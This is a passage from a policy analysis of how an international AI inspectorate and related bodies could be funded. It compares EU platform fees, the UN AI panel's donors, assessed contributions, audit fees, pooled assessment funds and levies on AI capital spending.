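C's exemption raises the other two fees by a fifth. Shielding caused the same problem at the IAEA, except that here a large platform can qualify for the exemption simply by making a loss. The Commission still recovers its full costs unless so many companies reach their maximum fee that the rest can't make up the difference.

TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, challenged their fees for 2023, arguing that the method for calculating them was flawed and made them pay too much. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the fees (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025).

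The companies won on a point of procedure. The Commission had adopted general rules for the fee in a delegated act, a type of law that the European Parliament and national governments can block. But it had set out its method for counting users in an implementing act. According to the legal journal eucrim, the court held that the method was a core part of the fee and therefore belonged in a delegated act.

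The judgments did not lead to immediate refunds, because the court kept the fees in force for up to twelve months after the judgments became final while the Commission corrected its mistake. This protected the budget for supervision. A new inspectorate would benefit from a similar rule, because a technical error in a fee could otherwise leave it without money in the middle of an investigation.

The Commission had used data from outside companies to estimate how many people used each platform. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, reported that the judges did not decide whether this was fair. The platforms could therefore challenge the estimates again, even under a properly adopted method.

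### Why companies pay

Companies pay most reliably when they would lose something they need by refusing. An inventor who doesn't pay WIPO loses the application, and a satellite operator that doesn't pay its fees can lose its frequencies. Oil companies get no comparable service from the compensation fund, so their governments have to compel them to pay. A platform cannot easily avoid the EU's fee without giving up hundreds of millions of users.

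Buyers needed carbon credits only to meet emissions limits. Demand collapsed when those limits became easier to meet and the EU changed its rules. Revenue from a levy on a market created by law can therefore collapse if the law changes.

Disputes are also rarer when the thing being charged for is easy to count. Each patent application has a date and a named applicant. Oil enters a limited number of ports and storage tanks, and governments' reports can be checked against trade records. Monthly users are much harder to count because one person may have several accounts or use several devices, and the platforms hold the best data. Carbon credits were as easy to count as patent applications, but this did not protect the income from them when their price fell.

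National law matters most when payers get little in return. The oil fund has no police or courts of its own, and its main recourse against a government that does not cooperate is to delay that government's compensation. This has been enough when the missing sums were small, but it might not be if a country with a fifth of the oil told its companies not to pay. A charge on AI chips or spending would face the same risk.

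A charge is also safer when members first decide how much money is needed and then divide that amount among the payers, as the oil fund and the EU do. The Adaptation Fund received a fixed share of the credits, so its income depended on their price. The inspectors in Iraq received a fixed share of oil revenue and ended up with far more than they could spend. WIPO charges a set fee for each application, so its income can rise or fall with demand, but its reserves can cover a bad year.

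### Whether companies gain influence over the body they pay for

An organisation that depends on an industry's money may hesitate to upset that industry. Any one applicant has little such influence over WIPO, because it received almost 550,000 international patent applications over 2024 and 2025. The EU's fee comes from a much smaller group of very large companies, which can afford years of litigation. Companies are entitled to object in court, and in this case the Commission had made a mistake. But a small inspectorate might settle a dispute to avoid the expense.

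The way a body charges can also bias its decisions. If a regulator earns money for each licence it grants, it loses income whenever it refuses one. An inspectorate that charges for each visit has a reason to make too many visits, or to avoid putting the companies it inspects out of business. Setting total fees to match the body's expected costs removes most of this bias, because a decision about one company then barely changes the body's income.

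Oil companies pay for the oil fund, but governments vote on its budget and charges. Shipping and insurance groups attend only as observers. If money collected for a major spill is left over, the fund returns it to the companies that paid, so it gains nothing by overcharging them. A government can still defend its own oil companies, but it has to persuade other governments, whose companies would pay more if it succeeded.

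A limit on each country's share of contributions can also spread the cost of a new fund and make it less dependent on one country. The IOPC Funds' Supplementary Fund provides extra compensation in some member states. When it first charged for its costs, in 2006, Japan accounted for 31.64% of the oil on which the charge was based. The fund's treaty limited contributions from any one country to 20% until the total amount of this oil passed a billion tonnes. On a charge of £1.4 million, the limit reduced the Japanese companies' bill from about £443,000 to £280,000, and companies elsewhere paid the difference.

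Velasco and colleagues recommend the same 20% limit on each contributor's share of votes, and want independent experts to review funding decisions. They studied funds that give out money, mostly from donors, and they describe their findings as hypotheses. Independent review would probably be more useful to an inspectorate than a voting limit, since the companies it inspects should have no votes.

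Most of the successful examples are bodies with little power over the companies that pay them. WIPO provides a service, and the oil fund compensates victims but does not inspect refineries. The EU's fee does pay for supervision, but the EU can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. An international inspectorate would have to rely on national governments for that kind of enforcement power, including those of the countries where the largest companies are based.

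## How today's international AI bodies are paid for

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can bill member states or charge companies. Both rely on borrowed staff and donations, as UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection body in Iraq, did before it received money from Iraqi oil sales.

The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms and summarise existing research in an annual report. They do not carry out inspections, and the Assembly excluded military uses of AI from their work. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and does not draft treaties. The panel and the Dialogue should therefore cost far less than an inspectorate.

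### New work without new money

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates". In practice, members approved new work without new money, so officials have to take staff time from something else. The Assembly also encourages governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to make voluntary contributions, and says these should be public. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) notes that the Dialogue received no new money from the regular budget.

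The Assembly kept the Dialogue's costs low by limiting it to two days a year and attaching it to existing meetings, first an ITU summit in Geneva and then a UN science and technology forum in New York. But it left donors to fund travel for delegates from developing countries. The Dialogue is supposed to include everyone, but the poorest countries may be the first to drop out if donors lose interest.

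In February 2026 a South African journalist, Sherwin Bryce-Pease, asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres how an organisation with no money would support the panel. He pointed out that the UN expected to run out of cash in July, the month of the first Dialogue. Guterres replied that he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according to the UN transcript. He also expected members to pay their dues and to change the rule on returning unspent money.

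Members changed the rule on 30 June, and the Dialogue went ahead the following week. The panel published its first report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said at the United Nations launch that its members wrote the report in about a month and a half. The rush was probably due more to the Dialogue's date than to the cash shortage. So far the shortage has affected how the UN staffs the panel more than the panel's ability to work.

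### Who does the work

The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists 21 people in its secretariat. Nine of them, including the coordinator, work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

| Role | People | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | UN digital office |
| Coordination and support | 3 | UN digital office |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | UN digital office |
| Communications | 3 | UN digital office |
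| Editing and drafting | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | ITU, UNESCO, and the UN's human rights, industrial development and peace operations bodies |

The list does not include costs, but at $200,000 a year each, the figure used earlier for a UN post in Geneva, 21 full-time staff would cost roughly $4.2 million a year. The actual staff cost is probably lower because many of them presumably have other duties, but meetings, travel and translation would add to the total. Even so, $4.2 million is only about 0.12% of the UN's regular budget for 2026, so members could easily afford the panel if they agreed to pay for it together.

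The digital office also has financial problems. In December 2024, while members were negotiating funding for the office's new duties, the UN's budget advisers recommended a phased approach. The office got only a handful of secure posts and still relies heavily on voluntary funding, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*. The panel could therefore lose staff if the office lost a donor, even if the panel's own donors kept giving.

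Many governments did not want the office to run the secretariat. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. UN bodies with overlapping mandates compete for a shrinking pool of donations, he writes, and some lobby governments to strengthen their own position at the expense of others. Governments wanted to draw on several agencies' expertise and limit the UN's role to administrative support.

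They got part of what they wanted. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the digital office coordinates the secretariat, but the secretariat includes staff from ITU and UNESCO, and UN officials do not review or approve the panel's findings. The editors report to the panel on the content of its work and to their university on administrative matters. Because the secretariat borrows staff from several agencies, no single office can stop the work by withdrawing its people. But each agency has its own budget to protect, and UNESCO has gone years without US dues.

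### Four donors and no published amounts

The secretariat thanked four donors in the preliminary report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy set up by eBay's founder. It said the panel could not have done its work without them. Spain had also offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, a contribution in kind.

These contributions are the clearest case of money or help that a UN body on AI has actually received, but the report does not show how much each donor gave, so a reader cannot tell whether one donor paid for nearly everything. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel for naming its donors without disclosing amounts or conditions, or separating cash from help in kind. The Assembly had asked for contributions to be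 public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names only weakly meets that request.

Tucker and colleagues said that this is not evidence of capture. They want donors to contribute to a common pool instead of earmarking their gifts. A pool protects the panel's choice of subjects much better than it protects its income. Suppose the panel needs $4 million and each of four donors gives $1 million. If one donor's gift pays for a study of AI and employment, that donor can end the study by withdrawing. If the money is pooled and a donor withdraws, the panel still loses $1 million but decides what to cut.

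The panel's links with the AI industry have also raised concerns. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, four of the 40 experts hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. Such ties do not prove that anyone changed a finding, and the panel did warn that AI power was becoming concentrated in a few companies and countries, which those companies are unlikely to have wanted. But a body with so few donors will struggle to dispel suspicions of influence while the amounts they give remain secret.

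### The obstacle to regular funding

Members could solve much of this by paying for the panel from the regular budget. Each member would then owe a share, including the United States, which opposes the panel. In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's 40 appointments and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the US representative calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

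At a 22% rate, the US share of a $4.2 million secretariat would be about $924,000, so cost is unlikely to be the main US objection. OPCW members moved funding for their chemical attack investigators from donations to the regular budget despite Russia's opposition, and UN members could do the same for the panel's secretariat despite US opposition. They may decide this isn't worth a dispute with their largest contributor while they are trying to persuade it to pay its existing debts. Voluntary funding allows the panel to work without US consent, but it doesn't require any other government to contribute.

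The panel's future is also uncertain because the Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies at a review during its session starting in September 2027, although the experts' terms run until February 2029. A donor considering a five-year gift would reasonably want to know the result first. Before the review, the panel has to produce its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

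### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The UN has set a far larger financial target for helping developing countries use AI. In 2024 member states asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways of paying for this, and his report came out in July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* summarises it. The report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, from tier 0, "AI nascent", to tier 4, "AI developers", and describes what a country needs to move up.

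It proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 and some others reach tier 2. The aim is for every country to have a minimum of skills, computing power, data and AI models, along with a national strategy. The fund would not pay for inspecting AI companies, but governments and foundations might see the two purposes as competing for the same money.

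Voluntary contributions from governments and foundations would provide the core funding. The report also suggests three ways of raising more:

- Large technology platforms would donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions.
- Cryptocurrency exchanges and similar businesses would contribute digital assets.
- Multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank, would finance projects jointly with the fund.

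The first idea resembles a levy that companies could refuse. The amount it raised would depend on which transactions counted. The table shows the value of transactions needed each year.

| Amount to raise | At 0.01% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million a year ($1 billion over four years) | $2.5 trillion | $500 billion |
| $750 million a year ($3 billion over four years) | $7.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
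| $3 billion in one year | $30 trillion | $6 trillion |

If the charge applied to all sales, ten companies with sales of $300 billion each would pay a total of $300 million a year at the lower rate and $1.5 billion at the higher one. The target could therefore be met if nearly all the biggest companies took part. But a company that joined would pay a charge that its competitors could avoid, and it could leave after one bad year. The oil spill fund does not have this problem because national law makes companies pay. Contributions of digital assets would be even less predictable, since their prices can collapse, as carbon credit prices did.

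The report also describes bonds that would let the fund spend pledged money before donors paid it. If donors promised $100 million a year for ten years and the fund could borrow at 4%, it could raise about $811 million at the start. Investors would lend on these terms only if they trusted the donors to keep paying, so the pledges would probably have to be legally binding. In another option, creditors would forgive a country's debt if it spent an agreed amount on AI. This could free money in the country's budget but would bring no cash into the fund.

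Donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries would sit on the committee guiding the fund. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and the fund would release money as countries achieved agreed results. That gives donors some assurance, but a tier 0 country may need to buy computers or train staff before it has any results to show. Velasco and colleagues suggest a first round of funding, usually for 12 months, with later payments depending on progress. They also list two other mechanisms from the Secretary-General's report: a platform to coordinate existing funders, and a service matching countries with contributions in kind.

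In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN's wider plans for spreading AI, which rely on private-sector investment and expertise, could leave developing countries more dependent on the companies that already dominate AI. This seems a particular risk with contributions in kind, because a company that donates computing time on its own servers gains a future customer, while a cash gift would let the country choose its supplier.

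### Targets, pledges and money

Guterres adopted the upper end of the range at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "Our target is $3 billion," he said, adding that this was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company (UN India). In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon (Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). He is stepping down after ten years in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*), so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the fund.

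The $3 billion is easy to confuse with other large sums recently announced for AI. Velasco and colleagues mention several, which were at very different stages.

| Initiative | Amount | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion | Target |
| Africa AI Fund, Kigali summit, April 2025 | $60 billion | Proposal by leaders |
| AI Scaling Hub, Rwanda and the Gates Foundation | $7.5 million | Pledge |
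| Current AI, Paris summit, February 2025 | $400 million | Initial endowment announced at launch |

The largest sum was the furthest from being paid. Current AI, which supports public datasets and open-source tools, had the strongest start because governments, foundations and companies set it up with initial funding. Even so, an announced endowment may arrive over several years, so cash received is a better guide to what an organisation can do. A useful public record of these initiatives would list pledges, signed agreements and payments separately.

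### National institutes

Governments have been more willing to fund their own AI institutes. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. In 2024 the US Congress provided up to $10 million for one year for an American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years that same year, an average of C$10 million a year. These were opening commitments and are a poor guide to present budgets.

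In November 2024 these institutes and others held the first meeting of an international network, whose members share methods and run joint tests. The network is not based on a treaty and has no scale of assessments for dividing its costs. Each government pays for its own experts, so a member that loses its domestic budget also stops contributing to the network.

| Body | Legal footing | Main source of money |
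|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | UK budget |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of the Commerce Department | Money appropriated by Congress |
| International network of institutes | Agreement between governments, without a treaty | Each member's own institute |
| European AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the EU's AI Act | EU budget |
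| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned by the UK government | UK government |
| UN panel and Dialogue | General Assembly resolution | Existing UN staff and voluntary contributions |

The European AI Office is the most secure of these bodies. EU law gives it the continuing job of enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI models, so governments cannot end that job just by declining to renew a programme. Its money comes from the EU budget, which members plan seven years at a time, although they still approve spending annually. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act did not include a supervisory fee like the one large online platforms pay. The office therefore avoids lawsuits over fees but must compete with other EU priorities for staff.

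The British and American institutes are easier to cut. Parliament and Congress approve their parent departments' budgets each year, and a minister or cabinet secretary can reorganise an office inside a department much more easily than governments can close a treaty body. This flexibility also helped Britain start work within months, which a new treaty organisation could not have done.

### A report for many countries with one sponsor

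Britain also supports the most prominent international review of AI risks outside the UN. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it commissioned Bengio to chair what became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. An advisory panel of 30 countries, including Britain, guides the project with representatives of the EU and the UN.

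The 30 countries give the report international standing, but no treaty obliges them to share its costs. If Britain stopped commissioning it, another government would have to volunteer to take it over. Britain also pays for its own institute, so a change of policy could cut funding for both in the same budget. That would weaken the international network, where the British institute is one of the main sources of expertise.

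The UN panel might cover some of the same ground, especially since Bengio chairs both projects. But its funding is less secure, and it must cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks. A modest cost-sharing agreement among the 30 countries would reduce the report's dependence on Britain. If the report cost £3 million a year, equal shares would be £100,000 each, and it would lose about 3% of its income if one contributor left.

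### Who would pay the outside evaluators

In 2026, several promises raised the question of who should pay for checks inside AI companies. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies met at the White House and signed a voluntary accord that covers external auditors, the Associated Press reported.

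Evaluators who have been promised access to an AI company still need someone to pay their salaries. The company could hire them directly, which is quick and puts the cost on the business creating the risk. But the evaluators would then depend on the company for both income and access. Suppose an evaluation group has a budget of $8 million and gets half of it from each of two AI companies. If a report led one of them to end its contract, the group would lose $4 million and might have to dismiss half its staff.

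Foundations could pay instead. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, said in 2025 that it did not accept funding from AI companies, though it used free access to their models and free computing credits. Foundation funding gives an evaluator more freedom to criticise a company, but donors would have to give more as the number of models grows. Governments could also pay, or lend staff from their institutes, but the work would then depend on the annual budgets described above. If AI companies paid into a shared fund, no company would pay its evaluator directly.

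Companies usually pay for their own financial audits. This works reasonably well because the law requires companies to have an auditor, and regulators can punish auditors who do poor work. The White House accord is voluntary, so a company could stop paying its auditor without breaking the law. Illinois law requires audits of AI developers, which creates a steadier demand for auditors. But a developer that can choose its own auditor can still switch to a more lenient one the following year.

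## Proposals for paying for an international AI inspectorate

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who would each work with one company at a time. An international inspectorate would have to check companies and governments in many countries, so it would need far more money, from sources that those it inspects could not easily cut off.

### What an inspectorate might cost

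In 2024 Curl compared the budgets of 20 international organisations and used them to estimate the annual cost of an AI body, depending on its job. The organisations ranged from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research on about $10 million a year, to the International Space Station, on which governments spend $3 billion a year.

| Job of the AI body | Estimated cost per year |
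|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
| Coordinating policy | $50 million to $500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and responding to crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1 billion to $10 billion |

An inspectorate would mainly enforce standards. The top of each range is ten times the bottom, so the table is more useful for ruling out a figure than for setting a budget. Curl calls the existing organisations imperfect proxies and doubts that money would be the main obstacle to enforcement. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate the supply of AI hardware and can already set rules together through export controls, so they have little reason to hand that power to an international body.

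The IAEA's costs give another rough estimate. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites. Dividing the €172.4 million safeguards budget proposed for 2026 by 3,000 gives about €57,000 per activity. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so the same budget comes to roughly €12,300 per day. Both averages include laboratories and analysts as well as visits, but exclude donor support.

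If an AI inspectorate had to monitor 100 data centres, visiting each one ten times a year would cost €57 million at the IAEA's average cost per visit. Keeping one inspector at each site every day would cost about €450 million, though a resident inspector should be cheaper per day than one who travels.

Some proposals would require inspectors to be on site almost constantly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers such AI an extinction risk. Under the treaty, inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about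 $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. With a threshold that low, inspectors might have thousands of sites to cover unless owners moved their chips into a few large data centres.

A more modest body would cost much less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests an agency that would harmonise and monitor countries' own rules on computing. National regulators could make most of the site visits at their own expense. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), about 400 scientists called in October 2026 for a body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Keeping a register takes far fewer people than inspecting data centres.

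Specialist pay could push up an inspectorate's costs, because AI companies want to hire the same people. If it needed 300 specialists and had to spend $500,000 a year on each instead of $200,000, its annual costs would rise by $90 million. Governments could lend it experts, but UNSCOM's experience in Iraq shows why an inspected country might not trust them.

Computing for tests is probably a smaller expense. Curl notes that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, produced leading research while spending only $30 million a year on computing. Research on risks often only needs enough computing to test and adjust existing models. The $30 million figure is from 2024, however, and a test in which a model works alone for many hours uses more computing than a list of questions. An inspectorate could save money by running its tests on the companies' computers, but a company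 could then interfere more easily.

A budget of $300 million a year is plausible for a body with real inspection powers. It is within Curl's range for enforcing standards and about one and a half times what the IAEA spends on safeguards.

### Contributions from governments

Two draft treaties each specify in a sentence or two how governments would pay. Article III of the draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require all members to pay assessed contributions, on a scale derived from the one the United Nations uses. Members could also give voluntary contributions for safety research and training.

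If every UN member joined and an inspectorate with a $300 million budget used the 2026 scale unchanged, the United States would owe 22%, or $66 million, and China 20%, or $60 million. The other members would pay the remaining $174 million. An executive council of 15 states would set the minimum and maximum rates by majority vote, so the other council members could outvote the United States on its own maximum rate. The article contains no penalty for paying late.

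Scher and colleagues propose charging only the members of the agreement's executive council, which at first would be the United States and China. The two would decide together how to divide the cost, and each would pay $150 million if they split it equally. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say over changes to the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. Their funding rule would also give other countries free inspections, which might help persuade reluctant ones to join.

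This arrangement depends heavily on both governments, because either could veto the budget and, with an equal split, either could halve the inspectorate's income by not paying. A nuclear plant keeps operating when the IAEA can't afford to inspect it, but under Scher and colleagues' draft, a training run above a certain size may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing. If a lack of money kept the inspectors at home, the run could not lawfully start. A government that wanted its companies to keep training models would therefore have a strong reason to pay, although one that wanted to hold back a rival might withhold money for the same reason.

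Curl does not draft a treaty, but he gives five principles for funding an AI body:

1. Members' contributions should reflect what they gain from it.
2. Members that cannot pay should get some flexibility, but the body should be able to penalise non-payment.
3. It should be able to do its core work without voluntary contributions.
4. It should have formal rules for earmarked gifts.
5. It should cover some of its costs through its own activities.

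To illustrate the first, Curl imagines a joint research body whose members pay according to how many of their researchers work there. At CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, Italians make up 16.1% of personnel and Germans 9.3%, so under this formula Italy would pay more than Germany despite its smaller economy. He would cap each country's contribution and keep voting rights separate from payment.

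An inspectorate could charge members according to their share of the world's AI computing, the obvious measure of their stake in it. Suppose the United States had 70%, China 15% and everyone else 15%. On a $300 million budget, the United States would owe $210 million, more than three times its bill on the UN scale, while China would owe $45 million, less than on the UN scale. Congress already caps what the United States pays for UN peacekeeping, so it is very unlikely to accept paying 70% of an AI inspectorate's budget. A 22% ceiling would reduce the US bill to $66 million, but China and the other members would then have to pay the remaining $234 million.

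If the aim is to charge those who benefit, computing is also the wrong measure. A country with no large data centres may gain the most from inspections in the United States and China, as South Korea argued about nuclear inspections in 1995. A stake-based scale is easier to defend as a charge on those who create the risk, like the possessor-pays rule for chemical weapons.

Curl's second principle comes partly from CERN's treatment of Greece. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between paying CERN and keeping its own research institutes open. CERN temporarily suspended Greece's fees instead of expelling it. For members that simply don't pay, an AI body could cut off access to model evaluations, emergency help or shared computing.

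In July 2026, Sam Altman called for a US-led forum that would make AI technology available to the countries and companies that follow its rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The threat of losing access to the best models might do more to persuade a finance ministry to pay than the threat of losing a vote. It would not work on the United States, because many of the companies that make those models are American.

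How much each country pays also depends on which others join. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). If the United States and China both stayed out of a $300 million body and all other UN members joined, Germany's bill would rise from about $17 million to $29 million. If only the 21 countries joined, Germany's bill would be higher still.

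That is affordable for a country like Germany, but a body without the US and China could not inspect the most important data centres. In May 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). China might object to paying a fifth of the budget of an organisation led by its main competitor.

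All these versions share the weakness of the IAEA and the OPCW, because the money has to pass through national budgets every year.

### Audit fees

Curl's fifth principle would raise some money without an annual vote. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to pay for an audit by the international body. In 2024 he counted 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. At about $200,000 each, they would pay $9 million a year in total, which he rounds to $10 million.

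Curl argues that companies could afford the fee because companies listed in the US spend an average of $2.2 million a year complying with a law on financial reporting. But the $9 million it would raise is only 3% of a $300 million budget. Covering the whole budget would require a fee of almost $6.7 million per company. The biggest companies could easily afford that, but a start-up might give up building its own model. Curl also warns that rules aimed at the most capable models could protect established companies from new competitors. A fee that rose with a company's size would reduce this problem.

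The number of payers could also change quickly. If mergers and failures reduced the 45 companies to 30, a body funded entirely by equal fees would have to raise each company's fee to $10 million, even if the number of data centres to inspect stayed the same.

Governments would need to make the audits compulsory in national law, and the companies could then pay the inspectorate directly. A legislature could still repeal the law, but that takes more effort than leaving a payment out of the next budget. The United States might accept a small fee that covered the cost of an audit, especially if Chinese companies paid the same rate. China would have to give foreign auditors access to its companies, which would probably be a harder concession than the fee.

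### A pooled fund for assessments

A shared fund could keep auditors from depending on the companies they check. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe how one might operate in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Philanthropy has paid for some assessments of AI models, but they consider it unpredictable and too small.

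Their AI Assessment Fund would work like this:

1. AI companies pay a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into the fund. Capital spending is money for long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips.
2. An independent non-profit organisation runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
3. The fund decides who qualifies as an assessor, then chooses and pays one for each assessment.
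4. Assessors who work with a single company move on after a set period, and they can report interference through a protected channel.

Koivula and Tlaie expect each leading company to pay $10 million to $50 million a year, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, provide the initial funding.

Companies have organised their own inspections before. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect boilers, the beginning of the TÜV organisations that now check cars and medical devices in Germany.

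The fund would stop a company from punishing an assessor by ending its contract. It would be less effective against companies acting together, since they could all cut their payments if they disliked the results. Any company could also leave, because the fund would be voluntary.

Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually charge lower premiums to companies that get assessed. They admit that this is difficult for AI because an AI failure, unlike a car accident, could harm people all over the world at once. This approach would also require clear laws on who is liable for damage.

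A fund like this could pay for assessments long before governments agree on a treaty, and it would not need money from any legislature. But it would not give anyone the right to inspect government data centres or companies that refused to take part. The United States would have little reason to object to a private scheme, though China might not trust one that American companies had started.

### A levy on AI spending

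Governments could turn the same idea into a compulsory levy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. A levy of 0.041% on that sum would raise about $300 million. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05%, the four companies would pay $362.5 million if all their capital spending counted.

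Who pays the $300 million depends on how it is raised. The US and Chinese columns in the table include both governments and companies, and I make no assumption about who ultimately bears the cost.

| Way of raising $300 million | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | $66 million | $60 million | $174 million |
| Equal shares for the United States and China | $150 million | $150 million | none |
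| Share of AI computing (assumed to be 70%, 15% and 15%) | $210 million | $45 million | $45 million |
| Equal fees from 45 companies (assumed to be 25 American, 10 Chinese and 10 others) | $167 million | $67 million | $67 million |
| Levy on four US companies | $300 million | none | none |

The levy would take the cost off governments' budgets but put all of it on American companies, so Washington would be unlikely to agree. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that President Trump withdrew the United States from an international deal on a 15% minimum corporate tax as soon as he returned to office. A levy on AI companies everywhere would look fairer, but it would not reduce the US share much if American companies still did most of the spending. If Chinese companies spent $100 billion and companies elsewhere spent $75 billion, the rate would fall to 0.033%, and the four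 American companies would still pay about $242 million.

China might welcome a levy that only American companies paid. If Chinese companies had to pay too, China would need to let an outside body check their accounts, including those of companies that don't publish detailed figures.

The levy's income would also depend on an investment boom. If the four companies' spending fell by half, to $362.5 billion, a fixed rate of 0.041% would raise only $150 million. The inspectors' work would not shrink in proportion, because existing data centres would still be running.

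Members could avoid this by setting the budget first and adjusting the rate each year, as the oil spill fund does. If spending halved, the rate would have to rise to 0.083%, or $83 for every $100,000, which is still too low for companies to change their plans to avoid it. Under the UN scale, the fall in spending would not change any member's bill.

Capital spending is also an imprecise measure of AI work. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, for example, while a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may have little capital spending of its own. Limiting the levy to AI spending would be fairer, but it would give companies a reason to label AI data centres as general cloud computing. Taxing all capital spending would lead to fewer disputes over what counts.

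How the levy is collected matters as much as its rate. If the US tax authorities collected it, the proceeds would go to the Treasury and Congress would have to approve each payment to the inspectorate, so the money would be no safer than an assessed contribution. If companies paid the inspectorate directly, Congress would need to pass a law only once.

Direct payment would make the inspectorate more dependent on the companies. If four companies paid equal shares of $75 million each, one of them could delay a quarter of the budget with a long court case. Governments could reduce the companies' influence by keeping them out of budget decisions and requiring them to pay while a case is in progress.

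### Selling permits for computing

Another proposal would charge for the computing that developers use to train their most powerful models. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) bases this proposal on the EU's carbon market, where polluters buy and sell a limited number of permits. He argues that computing is easier to regulate than a model's abilities because cloud companies already measure and bill for it.

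A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes and cap the total computing available for them. Developers would need permits for each unit of computing, and the number would depend on an independent assessment of their safeguards. They could trade permits with each other. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

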